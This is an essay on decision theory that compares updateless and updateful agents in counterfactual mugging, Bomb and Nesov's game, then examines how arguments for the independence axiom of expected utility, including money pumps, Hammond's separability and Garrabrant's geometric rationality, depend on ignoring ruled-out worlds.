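An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 and an agent that never pays ends up with nothing, whichever way the coin falls, so the refuser can no longer say that it did better in the actual world. Yet an updateful causal agent still refuses. After tails, its reward depends on what it would have done after heads, which it takes as settled, so paying just costs it $100. It reasons the same way after heads.

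One reply is that an agent can pay in this game without caring about any world it has ruled out. The agent's responses to heads and tails are correlated, because the two situations differ only in how the coin landed. If it pays after tails, it would very probably have paid after heads, so paying is evidence that it will receive $10,000 in the actual world. An evidential decision theorist can therefore condition on tails and still pay, as long as paying raises the probability of the reward by more than one percentage point. A commenter on *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, a later variant, thought that the original symmetric game amounted to offering $10,000 for $100, and did not see how counterfactual worlds were relevant.

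The agent sees heads in one case and tails in the other, but that difference does not seem relevant to whether its responses match. Similarly, we would expect identical twins to choose alike in a prisoner's dilemma even if one played in a room with green walls and the other in a room with blue walls.

A defender of the argument tried to weaken the correlation by having Omega ask for $200 after tails and $100 after heads. An agent that always pays then ends up with $9,800 or $9,900, and an agent could consistently agree to one price and reject the other. But an agent that would pay $100 for a chance at $10,000 would probably also pay $200. After tails, paying is worthwhile if it raises the probability of the reward by just over two percentage points, so an evidential agent will probably still pay.

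To finish the repair, the two requests would have to differ so much that an agent's response to one was no evidence about its response to the other. Updateful agents of both kinds would then refuse twice and get nothing, while an updateless agent would be richer in every world. This is uncomfortable for the opponent, because updateful agents would do worse for certain and not just on average. But the opponent can reply, as Hedden does about the nobleman's two gifts, that each refusal is the better act when the other response is held fixed, even though refusing twice is worse than paying twice.

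The symmetric game shows that an agent can lose money by ignoring how it would have responded to a different observation. An opponent of paying can accept this and still refuse in Nesov's game. After tails, the agent will receive no money whatever it would have done after heads, so the correlation between its two responses cannot change what it actually receives.

### The predictor's simulation

Stastny argues that an agent who hears "tails" may be Omega's simulation, which gives even an updateful agent a reason to pay. The argument relies on the agent's updated beliefs about which copy it is, so an opponent of updateless decision theory can accept it without becoming updateless.

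The result depends on what the agent wants for its copies. A commenter on MacAskill's essay explored this using Bomb by first asking what the simulated person sees. If she sees an empty Left box, she takes Left. Anyone who sees a bomb then knows that she is the real person and that the predictor has made a mistake, so she should take Right, which UDT also recommends. But if the simulated person also sees a bomb, someone who sees one can't tell whether she is real.

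Suppose she is so selfish that she cares only about whichever of the two people she is. If she is simulated, the simulation will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left will kill her, so she should take Right. The same kind of selfishness reverses the result in Nesov's game. A simulated agent gets nothing from either answer, and a real one loses $100 by paying, so at even odds the expected value of paying is −$50.

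The commenter argued that UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness. Its utility function ranks complete histories of the world, and a history doesn't specify which of the people in it is "me". An agent that uses such a function has to treat its copies' interests as its own. The commenter saw no problem with this for an AI, since it doesn't seem to make sense to give one selfish values, but thought people plausibly do have them. Another participant pointed out that before opening her eyes, even the selfish person would want to bind herself to taking Left. The commenter answered that she had not done so, and the other participant agreed that it would then seem rational for her to choose Right. This concession means that someone can find UDT's reasoning about policies attractive and still think it gives the wrong answer for people with certain ordinary values.

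Another version of the argument doesn't require a running simulation. A LessWrong user responded to Schwarz that the blackmail story leaves open whether the person receiving the threat is real or only a possibility the blackmailer is considering. On this account, that person's decision determines which, and someone who refuses is probably hypothetical. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical.

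Schwarz seems right about this unless the prediction involves someone who has experiences. A predictor might be accurate without simulating anyone, perhaps by using statistics about similar people. The claim that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person must itself be conscious is a strong one to base the $100 payment on. UDT's own argument for paying depends only on whether the prediction follows the agent's policy, so it doesn't need that claim.

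### Caring about the other branch

An agent might pay because it cares what happens in the world where the coin landed heads. Expected utility theory places few limits on what an agent may value, so an opponent can regard this as a preference like any other. Schwarz similarly recommends that anyone who wants to design a successful agent change what it wants rather than its decision theory.

In Schwarz's example, two twins each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish twin does better by confessing, whatever the other does. If she minds her twin's years as much as her own, staying silent is never worse. Her silence cuts their total from ten years to two if the other twin is silent, and the total is ten either way if the other confesses. Similarly, a man with enough pride will refuse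 to pay a blackmailer because he would rather they both suffer than give in to her.

This makes paying Omega reasonable for an agent that cares about the heads world and thinks its answer matters there. If the agent weights that world by its prior probability, it will act just as an updateless agent does, so the opponent has to accept that updateless behaviour can be rational. But the opponent doesn't have to behave that way, because nothing here shows that someone who doesn't care about ruled-out worlds ought to care about them.

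MacAskill and Schwarz could accept the view that these verdicts are a form of cooperation with one's past self, because it too replaces a claim about rationality with a claim about what an agent values. On this view, someone who takes Left in Bomb is being loyal to an earlier self who would have accepted a tiny risk of death to avoid the cost of taking Right. Whether a real person could do this is a psychological question.

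It is less clear why an agent should be loyal to its past self. If Hedden is right, an earlier self has no more authority over what is rational now than another person does. And since the agent in Nesov's game never made a plan, it would have to be loyal to a hypothetical one, which it can find only by doing the updateless calculation.

### Which agents end up richer?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for functional decision theory largely on the basis that its followers get more of what they want. Causal decision theorists have faced this argument before, because people who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually leave with more money than people who take both. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe how they can answer. Among people who enter a room with only $1,000 in it, those who take both boxes do better, and the same is true among people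 who enter a room with $1,001,000. One-boxers tend to enter rooms with more money, but causal decision theorists consider that irrelevant.

In Nesov's game, the comparison also depends on the group.

| Group | Average for agents that would pay | Average for agents that would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who plays | +$4,950 | $0 |
| Those whose coin lands heads | +$10,000 | $0 |
| Those whose coin lands tails | −$100 | $0 |

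Refusers end up $10,000 behind payers if the coin lands heads. But agents only have a decision to make after tails, when Omega asks them for money, and among those agents refusers do better by $100. Defenders of paying average over everyone who plays, while defenders of refusing average only over those who have to choose, and each choice of group already favours one of the answers.

Schwarz accepts that selfish followers of functional decision theory often do better on average across a population. He prefers to test a theory on a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them, though he says he can't prove this test is better. A commenter objected that functional agents rarely face the cases in which they do worse, since a good predictor seldom blackmails someone who would refuse. This is true, but it defends the theory only if we should give less weight to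 situations that a policy makes rare. It also doesn't apply to Nesov's game, where half of the agents that would pay lose money.

People can even disagree about whether the average used to compare decision theories should include those who never exist. In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, he might well not exist, and he would rather have a miserable life than none. The theory therefore tells him to have children. Schwarz concludes that agents who follow functional decision theory have much worse lives here than those who follow causal decision theory. A defender could reply that if the father had followed causal decision theory, there would probably be no son to enjoy the better life.

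A precise measure of performance would make such choices explicit. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) imagines a policy-maker who can impose a decision theory on a whole population, perhaps through education, and compares the average utility that would result. Under the theory that does best by this measure, each agent takes the action that would give it the highest expected utility, calculated from a model of its own case instead of the population average. Sjölander proves this on the assumption that the agents' models are correct and that the decision theory affects their utility only through the actions it leads them to take.

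Newcomb's problem violates the second condition if the predictor responds to the agent's decision theory, because the theory then affects what is in the box as well as what the agent does. Suppose that imposing causal instead of evidential decision theory on an agent raises by $\Delta$ the probability that the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, causal decision theory performs better only if $\Delta$ is below 0.001.

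Nesov's game violates the condition even more clearly, because after heads Omega rewards an agent that has done nothing. A policy-maker who acted before the toss would impose a theory that tells agents to pay, provided Omega's predictions responded to the change. But if the policy-maker could reach only agents that had already heard "tails", it would impose a theory that tells them to refuse. Sjölander's measure makes the question precise, but someone still has to choose the population and when the policy-maker acts.

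Isaacs and Levinstein suggest that, because every sensible decision theory is optimal by its own standard, the best objection to a theory is a case that makes its standard look foolish. They offer such a case against evidential decision theory. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, they show him a light that is either red or green. Normally, the probability of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure that any later light is also red. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he knows that he will always respond to a red light in the same way.

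John sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, he should put the probability of torture at 0.9. If he pays, the light may be one he rigged earlier, which makes it weaker evidence. In a version where the two lights differ in brightness, the probability if he pays is about 0.867. An evidential decision theorist therefore pays, although paying doesn't change how the coin landed. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a company for false warnings of migraines so that each warning will be less upsetting.

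Under functional decision theory, John should not pay, because the output of his decision procedure does not influence the coin. Ranking policies by the prior gives the same answer, since John's chance of torture is one half under either policy and a policy of paying costs him $1.09 on average. Meacham's cohesive decision theory also gives him no reason to pay. These theories can therefore recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem without recommending that people pay for good news.

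Passing this test removes one suspicion about updateless choice, but the Bomb thought experiment applies the same kind of test to updateless choice's own standard, which ranks acts by the prior. MacAskill thinks an agent that takes the box with the bomb shows that this standard is foolish, while Demski thinks the agent made a very good bet and lost.

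## How does the case for expected utility rely on ignoring ruled-out worlds?

MacAskill and Demski disagree about which worlds should count once the agent has seen the bomb, but neither questions scoring options by expected utility. The usual justification for doing so is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. One of its axioms needs defending, and the best-known defence assumes that an agent disregards whatever its observations have ruled out.

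### Four axioms and an average

The theorem concerns *lotteries*, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. It puts four conditions on an agent's preferences among them. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z. Continuity means that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse. The last condition is the *independence axiom*. Write $pA+(1-p)C$ for a lottery that gives A with probability $p$ and otherwise C, and $\succ$ for the agent's preference. Then

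$$A\succ B\ \Rightarrow\ pA+(1-p)C\ \succ\ pB+(1-p)C$$

for every lottery C and every $p$ between 0 and 1.

If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher value of $\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $x_i$. The converse also holds, so an agent that breaks any of the conditions is not maximising expected utility (Gustafsson 2020, *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*).

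The theorem constructs $u$ from the agent's choices among lotteries, so $u$ already includes the agent's attitude to risk. *On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong essay, warns against reading the theorem as advice to average how much one would enjoy each outcome.

The construction of the utility function shows what independence contributes. Suppose the possible prizes are $0, $1 million and $5 million, and we set the utility of $0 to 0 and the utility of $5 million to 1. If the agent is indifferent between a certain $1 million and a 95% chance of $5 million with a 5% chance of nothing, then $u(\$1\text{M})$ is 0.95.

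This agent values $1 million the same as a 95% chance of $5 million. The axioms together imply that we can swap one for the other inside a lottery without making the lottery better or worse, so an 11% chance of $1 million is worth the same as a 0.11 × 0.95 = 10.45% chance of $5 million. Replacing every prize in a lottery this way reduces it to a single chance of $5 million, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility. Each prize contributes its probability times a fixed number, so expected utility is linear in the probabilities. Without independence, the number need not be fixed. For example, $1 million might be worth a 95% chance of $5 million on its own but only an 85% chance when the agent will probably get nothing.

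### Allais preferences

Many people's choices look like that. The economist Maurice Allais described the pattern in 1953. In a simple version, the agent prefers $1 million for certain to a 10/11 chance of $5 million, because it doesn't want to risk ending up with nothing. But it prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, because it will probably get nothing either way, and five times the money seems worth a one-percentage-point lower chance of winning.

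No utility function fits both preferences. With the utility of nothing at 0, the first requires

$$u(\$1\text{M})>\tfrac{10}{11}\,u(\$5\text{M})$$

Multiplying both sides by 0.11 gives $0.11\,u(\$1\text{M})>0.10\,u(\$5\text{M})$, but the second preference requires the reverse inequality. In terms of the axiom, A is the certain $1 million, B is the 10/11 chance of $5 million, C is receiving nothing, and $p$ is 0.11.

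Allais's original prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs. In Gustafsson's retelling in dollars, the first choice is between a certain $1 million and a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second choice is the same as in the simple version. This pair of preferences does not by itself break the axiom as stated above, but it does once the agent also has a preference between A and B, which the simple version already includes.

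### A hundred tickets

To turn these preferences into a sequence of choices, suppose an organiser draws one of 100 numbered tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing. If the number is 11 or lower, the organiser says so without revealing the number. The agent then chooses between $1 million and a gamble that pays $5 million unless the ticket is number 11.

| Plan for a low ticket | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
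|---|---|---|---|
| Take the million | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Take the gamble | $5 million | $0 | $0 |

Before the draw, the agent compares an 11% chance of $1 million (the upper row) with a 10% chance of $5 million (the lower row), and plans to gamble on the $5 million. The organiser then announces that the ticket is low. If the agent conditions on this, the last column disappears, and rescaling turns the 10% chance of $5 million into 10/11 and the 11% chance of $1 million into certainty. The agent now prefers the $1 million. It had already planned for this announcement, because its plan was only about what to do if the ticket was low.

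For the commuter with the umbrella, rescaling could not change which action scored highest. Here the agent's preference reverses after the announcement, even though the odds of $5 million against $1 million stay at 10 to 11.

A dealer can charge for the reversal. Suppose the agent starts with the right to the million if the ticket is low. Before the draw, the dealer offers to swap this right for the gamble for $100. If the ticket is low, the dealer will offer to swap it back for another $100. The agent knows about both offers from the beginning, and would pay $100 to act on each of its preferences.

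A *naive* agent picks the plan that looks best now without asking whether it will follow through. That plan is to buy the gamble and keep it, so the agent pays $100. If the ticket is low, the agent pays another $100 to get the million back. It is then $200 poorer than if it had refused both offers, and on any other ticket it is $100 poorer.

A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will do later and treats that as fixed. It foresees that it would change the gamble back, so paying the first $100 would get it nothing. It refuses to pay and loses no money. A *resolute* agent buys the gamble, refuses to change it back, and gets what it wanted at the start for $100.

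Foresight does not protect an agent against every sequence of offers. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes one that works against sophisticated agents. This time the agent starts with the gamble. If the ticket is low, the dealer will offer to swap the gamble for the million at no charge. Before the draw, the dealer offers to cancel that swap for $100. The sophisticated agent knows it would accept the swap, so declining to pay would leave it with an 11% chance of $1 million. It prefers a 10% chance of $5 million, even after subtracting $100, so it pays. Whichever ticket comes up, it is $100 worse off than if it had refused both offers.

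| Agent | Starts with the million | Starts with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pays $100, then $100 more on a low ticket, and has the million again | Pays nothing and swaps to the million on a low ticket |
| Sophisticated | Pays nothing and keeps the million | Pays $100 and keeps the gamble |
| Resolute | Pays $100 and gets the gamble | Pays nothing and keeps the gamble |

A *money pump* is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew the offers in advance. By this definition, each sequence pumps one of the three agents. Neither pumps the resolute agent, which pays a single fee for something it did not have. *On The Independence Axiom* originally claimed that sophisticated agents are immune to money pumps, but it was corrected after a commenter, Elliott Thornley, pointed out that they can end up paying for what they could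 have kept.

The naive agent avoids the fee that the sophisticated one pays, which is less odd than it seems. In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz distinguished three similar types of agent. His counterpart to the resolute agent was the "precommitter", who fixes the whole strategy at the outset. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021), a survey of later work, argues that there is no common standard for ranking the three types. It cites a stopping problem in which the sophisticated agent acts too early and does worse in the long run than the naive one.

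This kind of pump works only against an agent that reverses its preference outright. An agent that prefers A to B, but is indifferent once each is mixed with C, also violates the axiom. Gustafsson handles this case by making A slightly worse, so that the agent still prefers it to B. The mixture containing the worsened A should be worse than the one containing the original A and so, by transitivity, worse than the one containing B, which gives the dealer a reversal to exploit. The argument for the full axiom therefore depends on several assumptions besides the pump, including completeness, transitivity and the principle that making one prize worse makes a lottery worse.

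Gustafsson aims the argument at the agent's preferences, not at any one trade. The sophisticated agent was sensible to pay $100, given that it would accept the million later. But the prediction that it would accept the million depends not only on its preferences but also on the assumption that, after a low ticket is drawn, it compares the million and the gamble as though tickets 12 to 100 had never been in the draw.

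### Hammond's result

The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that assumptions of this kind lead to the independence axiom in general. His paper opens with the "almost unquestioned hypothesis" that people value acts by their consequences (quoted by the philosopher Isaac Levi in discussing the paper). Stated this way, the hypothesis sounds too weak to rule out Allais's choices.

Suppose that a chance event leads with probability $p$ to a choice between A and B, and otherwise leads to C. The agent's two possible plans amount to the lotteries $pA+(1-p)C$ and $pB+(1-p)C$. *Separability* requires that its choice at any point depend only on what can still happen from there, so if it reaches the choice between A and B, it must choose as it would if C had never been possible. *Dynamic consistency* requires it to make the choice it planned to make. Together, these requirements imply that, whatever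 C is, the agent prefers the first plan exactly when it prefers A to B, which is the independence axiom.

The proof also assumes that the agent values a plan just as it values the lottery the plan amounts to, however many steps the plan takes. Bradley and Stefánsson call this assumption reduction in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. The agent must obey these rules in every finite decision tree, including ones it will never face, because each combination of A, B, C and $p$ needs its own tree.

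C is part of both plans, but a definition removes it from the later choice. In Hammond's (2022) restatement, in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, an agent that reaches a point in a tree faces a new "continuation" tree, which contains only that point and everything that can follow it. This applies the zeroing from the umbrella example to a tree. In the ticket example, the continuation tree after a low ticket contains the million and the gamble, but not the 89 tickets that would have paid nothing.

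Hammond's later version requires an agent's behaviour in any tree to lead to whatever it would choose from the set of lotteries available there, and the same must hold in every continuation tree. It does not separately require plans to be dynamically consistent, because agents often revise their plans and what counts is what they actually do. The agent's act must therefore match its choice between the mixtures before the draw and its choice between A and B alone after the draw. For an agent with Allais preferences, neither taking the million nor taking the gamble meets both requirements. Completeness and transitivity also follow from Hammond's conditions, though continuity is a further assumption.

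For an agent that already maximises expected utility, separability costs nothing in these trees. Writing $V$ for its score,

$$V(pA+(1-p)C)=p\,V(A)+(1-p)\,V(C)$$

and the term for C is the same in both plans, so it cancels. Such an agent can forget C or remember it and will choose the same way. For any agent whose valuation of A against B depends on C, forgetting C can change the decision. To require separability of that agent is to require that it ignore something its preferences are about.

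*On The Independence Axiom* points out that Hammond's argument shows dynamic consistency and separability together imply independence, so an agent can violate independence and still carry out its plans if it gives up separability. The dealer profits from an agent that keeps separability and rejects independence. The example doesn't show whether that agent should give up separability or accept independence.

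### One treat and two children

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), the economist Mark Machina argued that it makes no sense to impose separability on people whose preferences are not separable in the first place. In the best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either directly. This conflicts with expected utility theory, under which tossing a coin between two equally good results should be no better than picking Abigail.

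Benjamin's mother tosses the coin and Abigail wins. Benjamin reminds his mother that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. By separability he would be right, because the only options left are giving Abigail the treat and tossing again, and his mother preferred the toss when she had those options before. She would also have to agree after every later toss, so nobody would ever get the treat.

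The mother refuses to toss again, because Benjamin has already had his chance. Machina's rule for later choices supports her refusal because it keeps branches that did not happen in the calculation. Before the first toss, a plan to give Abigail the treat after heads and Benjamin the treat after tails gives each child a 50% chance. A plan to toss again after heads would give Benjamin a 75% chance and Abigail 25%. The mother wants equal chances, so she should not toss again, but she has to count the tails branch to see this, even though it can no longer happen.

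The same rule makes an agent with Allais preferences keep to its plan. After a low ticket, it still compares an 11% chance of $1 million with a 10% chance of $5 million, and it chooses the latter. On Machina's view, the agent has already borne the risk of tickets 12 to 100, and that past risk can still affect its choice, much as what someone had for lunch can affect what she wants for dinner.

Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, not about a forgone branch, so Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it because her mother picked her. Once we describe the outcomes properly, the mother prefers the fair ones and satisfies independence. Bradley and Stefánsson think her preference is reasonable despite the threat of dynamic inconsistency. They explain it by supposing that a 50% chance of a treat is worth more than half as much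 as a certain treat. They leave open whether to include the children's chances in the description of the outcomes or to give up independence.

Redescription seems right for the mother, since whether a procedure was fair is a fact about what happened to the children. It is less convincing for Allais preferences. Thornley suggests that getting nothing is worse for someone who had only a 1% chance of getting nothing, because she will be more disappointed. If so, the outcomes differ and the preferences don't violate the axiom. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that the same move could make any pattern of choices consistent with the axiom. Gustafsson avoids this by counting two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. The axiom then still rules out some patterns of choice, but whether it rules out Allais preferences depends on which concerns are rational,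 which can't be determined from the axiom itself.

One commenter proposed a test that would remove the disappointment by giving the money to a charity and never telling the person choosing how much it received. Another commenter said they would still make Allais's choices, because a charity with little money would suffer badly if it got nothing. But that reason concerns how much the first million is worth, which $u$ can already reflect, and no value of $u(\$1\text{M})$ satisfies both inequalities. If many people chose this way after thinking it through, disappointment would not fully explain the pattern.

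### The resolute agent's dilemma

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended the resolute agent in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). This agent surveys the whole decision tree, picks the best plan and carries it out without re-evaluating it along the way. Like Machina's agent, it keeps dynamic consistency and gives up separability. But while Machina's agent might still want the gamble after a low ticket, McClennen's takes it because that was the plan, even if it would have chosen the million had it made no plan.

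Gustafsson asks what the resolute agent prefers when it has to choose. If it prefers the million and takes the gamble anyway, it acts against its own preference, which seems irrational. The agent might say that following the plan is better than never having made one. But that comparison no longer applies after a low ticket, because the alternative to following the plan is then to take the million, which the agent prefers.

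Perhaps adopting the plan changed the agent's preference, and it now wants the gamble. The agent then escapes the dealer, but Gustafsson thinks this still supports the argument, because having to replace its preferences to avoid exploitation suggests something was wrong with the old ones. Thornley raises the same dilemma in the discussion of *On The Independence Axiom*.

An agent that made itself unable to accept the million would face neither problem. But that requires an extra option at the start, like signing a contract, which the tree of tickets does not contain. If we add this option, the dealer can charge for it, and the sophisticated agent already pays $100 for exactly that.

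The essay answers that the dilemma assumes the wrong preferences, because the agent's preferences were always about whole plans, or "trajectories". On this view, the agent prefers the plan with the gamble before the draw and still prefers it after drawing a low ticket, so it takes the gamble without acting against its preferences or changing them. It would choose a certain $1 million over a 10/11 chance of $5 million if that were the whole problem, but after the draw that choice is only part of a larger plan.

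This gets the agent out of the dilemma, provided it really has such preferences. The essay's example illustrates this poorly. Its agent maximises the long-run growth of its wealth, and commenters pointed out that in many settings such an agent behaves like one that maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth, which satisfies independence. The answer also makes the resolute agent hard to tell apart from Machina's, and it has to meet Gustafsson's objection to agents that care how they arrived at an outcome. It must explain why, once the ticket is low, the agent should care about 89 tickets that can no longer come up. Gustafsson compares caring about lost opportunities to honouring a sunk cost. A commenter on the essay adds that ignoring separability means passing up an option that would satisfy the agent better in its present circumstances, and that losses of this kind are what made money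 pumps seem bad in the first place.

The comparison with sunk costs assumes that only what is still possible can matter, which is the principle in dispute. Someone who keeps putting money into a failed business is usually making a mistake by her own standards and will admit it on reflection, whereas the mother who refuses a second toss would not call her refusal a mistake. The commenter's objection also applies to both agents. The resolute agent refuses the million after a low ticket, which is a loss judged by its preference for the million, but refusing lets it avoid the sophisticated agent's loss of $100 on every ticket.

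A harder problem for preferences about whole plans is deciding when a plan begins. Suppose someone offers the agent a choice between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. It takes the million, as Allais would expect. But imagine that a year ago it had an 11% chance of receiving this offer and would otherwise have got nothing. If its plan began then, it should take the gamble. The agent can keep its preference for certainty only by starting the plan late enough, and that preference doesn't determine when to start. An expected utility maximiser doesn't have this problem in trees like Hammond's, because it makes the same choice from either starting point.

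### Where the updateless agent gets off

An updateless agent can accept most of Hammond's argument, including the claim that a plan is worth as much as the lottery it amounts to. It is also dynamically consistent, because it follows the policy that is best by its prior. It rejects, however, the assumption that its choice should depend only on the continuation tree. After learning that a low ticket was drawn, it believes that the number is 11 or lower and would bet accordingly, but its choice still takes into account the other 89 tickets that could have been drawn.

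In the dealer's second sequence, the sale depends on the prediction that the agent will swap the gamble for the million. An updateless agent with Allais preferences knows that it will refuse the swap, so it won't pay $100 to have the offer cancelled. Unlike McClennen's agent, it doesn't need to have resolved beforehand to take the gamble, so it would take it even if it first heard of the tickets after the organiser had announced a low one.

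Nesov's game also breaks Hammond's assumption that every branch ends in a fixed consequence, because what Omega pays after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails. A tree with fixed consequences can represent the game only if we treat the choice of a policy as a single decision at the start, which leaves no later choice where separability could apply.

An agent can reject separability without having Allais preferences. Every updateless calculation so far has ranked policies by expected utility, which satisfies independence. But Hammond's argument gives the updateless agent no reason to rank policies that way, and Garrabrant claims the same is true of every argument for utility he knows of. The dealer doesn't give the agent a reason either, because an agent that sticks to its policy won't pay to undo it.

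## Does an updateless agent still have reason to maximise expected utility?

About two months before proposing UDT, Dai doubted the independence axiom for agents that don't know where in the world they are, in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009).

### Two vaccines

In Dai's example, someone makes an exact copy of a sleeping woman. She and the copy wake up in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives her vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. Both women want at least one of them to get a vaccine that works.

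Suppose exactly one of the vaccines works, and it is equally likely to be either. The women reason alike, so they press the same button. If they both press A or both press B, they have a 50% chance of success. If they both press C, they are certain to succeed.

Button C is obviously the right choice, but to a woman in one of the rooms it looks like a lottery. She is as likely to be the original as the copy, so C gives her vaccine A with probability 1/2 and vaccine B otherwise. Under expected utility theory, a lottery between two equally good prizes is no better than either prize.

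Dai thought the problem was what counts as a consequence of pressing a button. If the consequence is "I get vaccine A", its value depends on what the other woman gets, so it has no value of its own to average over the two rooms. If the consequence is "we both get vaccine A", it is the same in both rooms, so there is nothing to average and the probability of being the original doesn't affect the decision.

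Averaging over worlds still works here. A policy of pressing C succeeds both in the world where vaccine A works and in the world where vaccine B works. The mistake is to treat the woman's location as if it were a lottery. Dai found the independence axiom sensible for ordinary uncertainty, because if only one world is actual, preferences about that world shouldn't depend on what happens in the others.

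Nesov replied that the problem extends to every kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can trade with each other. Suppose a fair coin determines which of two agents will exist. Each could produce one unit of what it wants or three units of what the other wants. Each can expect half a unit of what it wants if both would serve themselves, and one and a half units if both would serve each other. The agents never meet, but both do better by the prior if each can work out what the other would do. Nesov considered independence an approximation that breaks down once agents can study counterfactual worlds this well.

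A sceptic in the same discussion replied that anyone who finds interactions between possible futures has represented those futures wrongly. That seems right for this trade. If we treat "each serves the other" as a single policy, it has a fixed result in each world, and both agents rank it higher by ordinary expected utility.

Combining the two agents' aims into a single ranking is harder. Dai described two AI systems that consider merging. One wants at least 60% of the universe to be paperclips, and the other wants at least 60% to be staples. A merged system that maximised an equally weighted sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal had even a slightly better chance, so the system with the other goal would refuse to merge. Both might agree to let a fair coin decide, but no weighted sum can rank a coin toss above both of its possible results.

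### An apple in one world and an orange in the other

In October 2009, Dai returned to the subject in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, noting that the various sets of axioms for expected utility all include independence in some form. Dai thought that human preferences clearly satisfy the axiom at least approximately, but found this puzzling.

Dai's example of a preference that violates the axiom involves three boxes. One contains an apple and another an orange. The third costs a penny and contains one fruit or the other, depending on a coin toss. The universe ends as soon as the agent has eaten, so a varied diet doesn't matter.

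An agent might want an apple if the coin landed heads and an orange if it landed tails. It would then have a reason to pay for a box filled that way, but not for a box filled the opposite way. Write $AO$ for an apple after heads and an orange after tails, and so on. If each world contributes its own separate amount to the total, then

$$U(AO)+U(OA)=U(AA)+U(OO)$$

whatever the fruits are worth in each world. The two mixed boxes can't both be better than the two plain ones.

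An agent that follows UDT can prefer both mixed boxes, because Dai's utility function is defined over the histories of all the worlds together. An agent with this preference wants different fruits in the two worlds and doesn't mind which world gets which. The mathematics allows this preference, though the example gives no reason to have it.

Dai also doubted that violating independence turns an agent into a money pump, arguing that this generally requires circular preferences. His doubt is justified for an agent that chooses a policy once and keeps to it, but not for agents in general. The sophisticated agent with Allais preferences has no circular preferences, yet it pays $100 for something it could have kept for free.

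### Garrabrant's argument

In December 2022, Garrabrant argued that the whole concept of expected utility maximisation is a mistake. He was responding to Yudkowsky's defence of the independence axiom, which uses a version of the Allais paradox. In that version, an agent sees how a coin has landed and then chooses as though the other result had never been possible. Garrabrant objected that a reflectively stable agent does not choose this way.

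Garrabrant says every argument he knows of for having a utility function assumes or implies that the agent stops caring about a world once an observation rules it out. An updateless agent continues to care, so none of these arguments applies to it. He thinks people who accepted updateless reasoning should then have reconsidered utility, but failed to notice that the arguments for it depended on updating.

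He suggested that UDT could work with any complete ranking of lotteries, even one that violates independence. Each policy leads to a lottery over outcomes under the prior, and the agent follows the policy whose lottery it ranks highest. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

UDT as Dai published it maximises expected utility. A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* suggested that UDT violates only "common sense independence", meaning that its actions look wrong when we examine them one at a time. Its ranking of policies can still satisfy the independence axiom.

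Refusing to condition on observations removes one defence of the independence axiom, but it doesn't make an agent violate the axiom. In counterfactual mugging, losing $100 is worse than losing nothing when considered alone, but paying is better by $4,950 on average once each option is combined with an even chance of heads. An agent can pay Omega and still satisfy independence, even though this reversal looks like a violation. The axiom applies only when both mixtures contain the same C, and here the heads branch is worth $10,000 to an agent that would pay and nothing to one that would refuse.

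### Atlanta, Boston or California

Garrabrant's example of a reasonable violation is a married couple, Alice and Bob, choosing where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only options they would move to Boston. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California, which he would much prefer to either city. Alice likes California about as much as Boston. They will go to California if the offer comes, and they need to decide what to do if it doesn't.

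They choose Atlanta. Bob already has a good chance of getting what he most wants, so they think it fair for Alice to have her way if the offer never comes.

Garrabrant models such a couple by taking each partner's expected utility and combining the two with a geometric average. In general, a *geometrically rational* agent has one or more utility functions $U_i$, with weights $w_i$ that sum to one, and ranks a lottery $L$ by

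$$G(L)=\prod_i\big(E_L[U_i]\big)^{w_i}$$

Here $E_L[U_i]$ is the expected value of $U_i$ under the lottery. An agent with a single utility function is an ordinary expected utility maximiser. With two equal weights, the score is the square root of the product of the two expected utilities, so we can rank the couple's options by that product. The utilities in this table are illustrative.

| Plan | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
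|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
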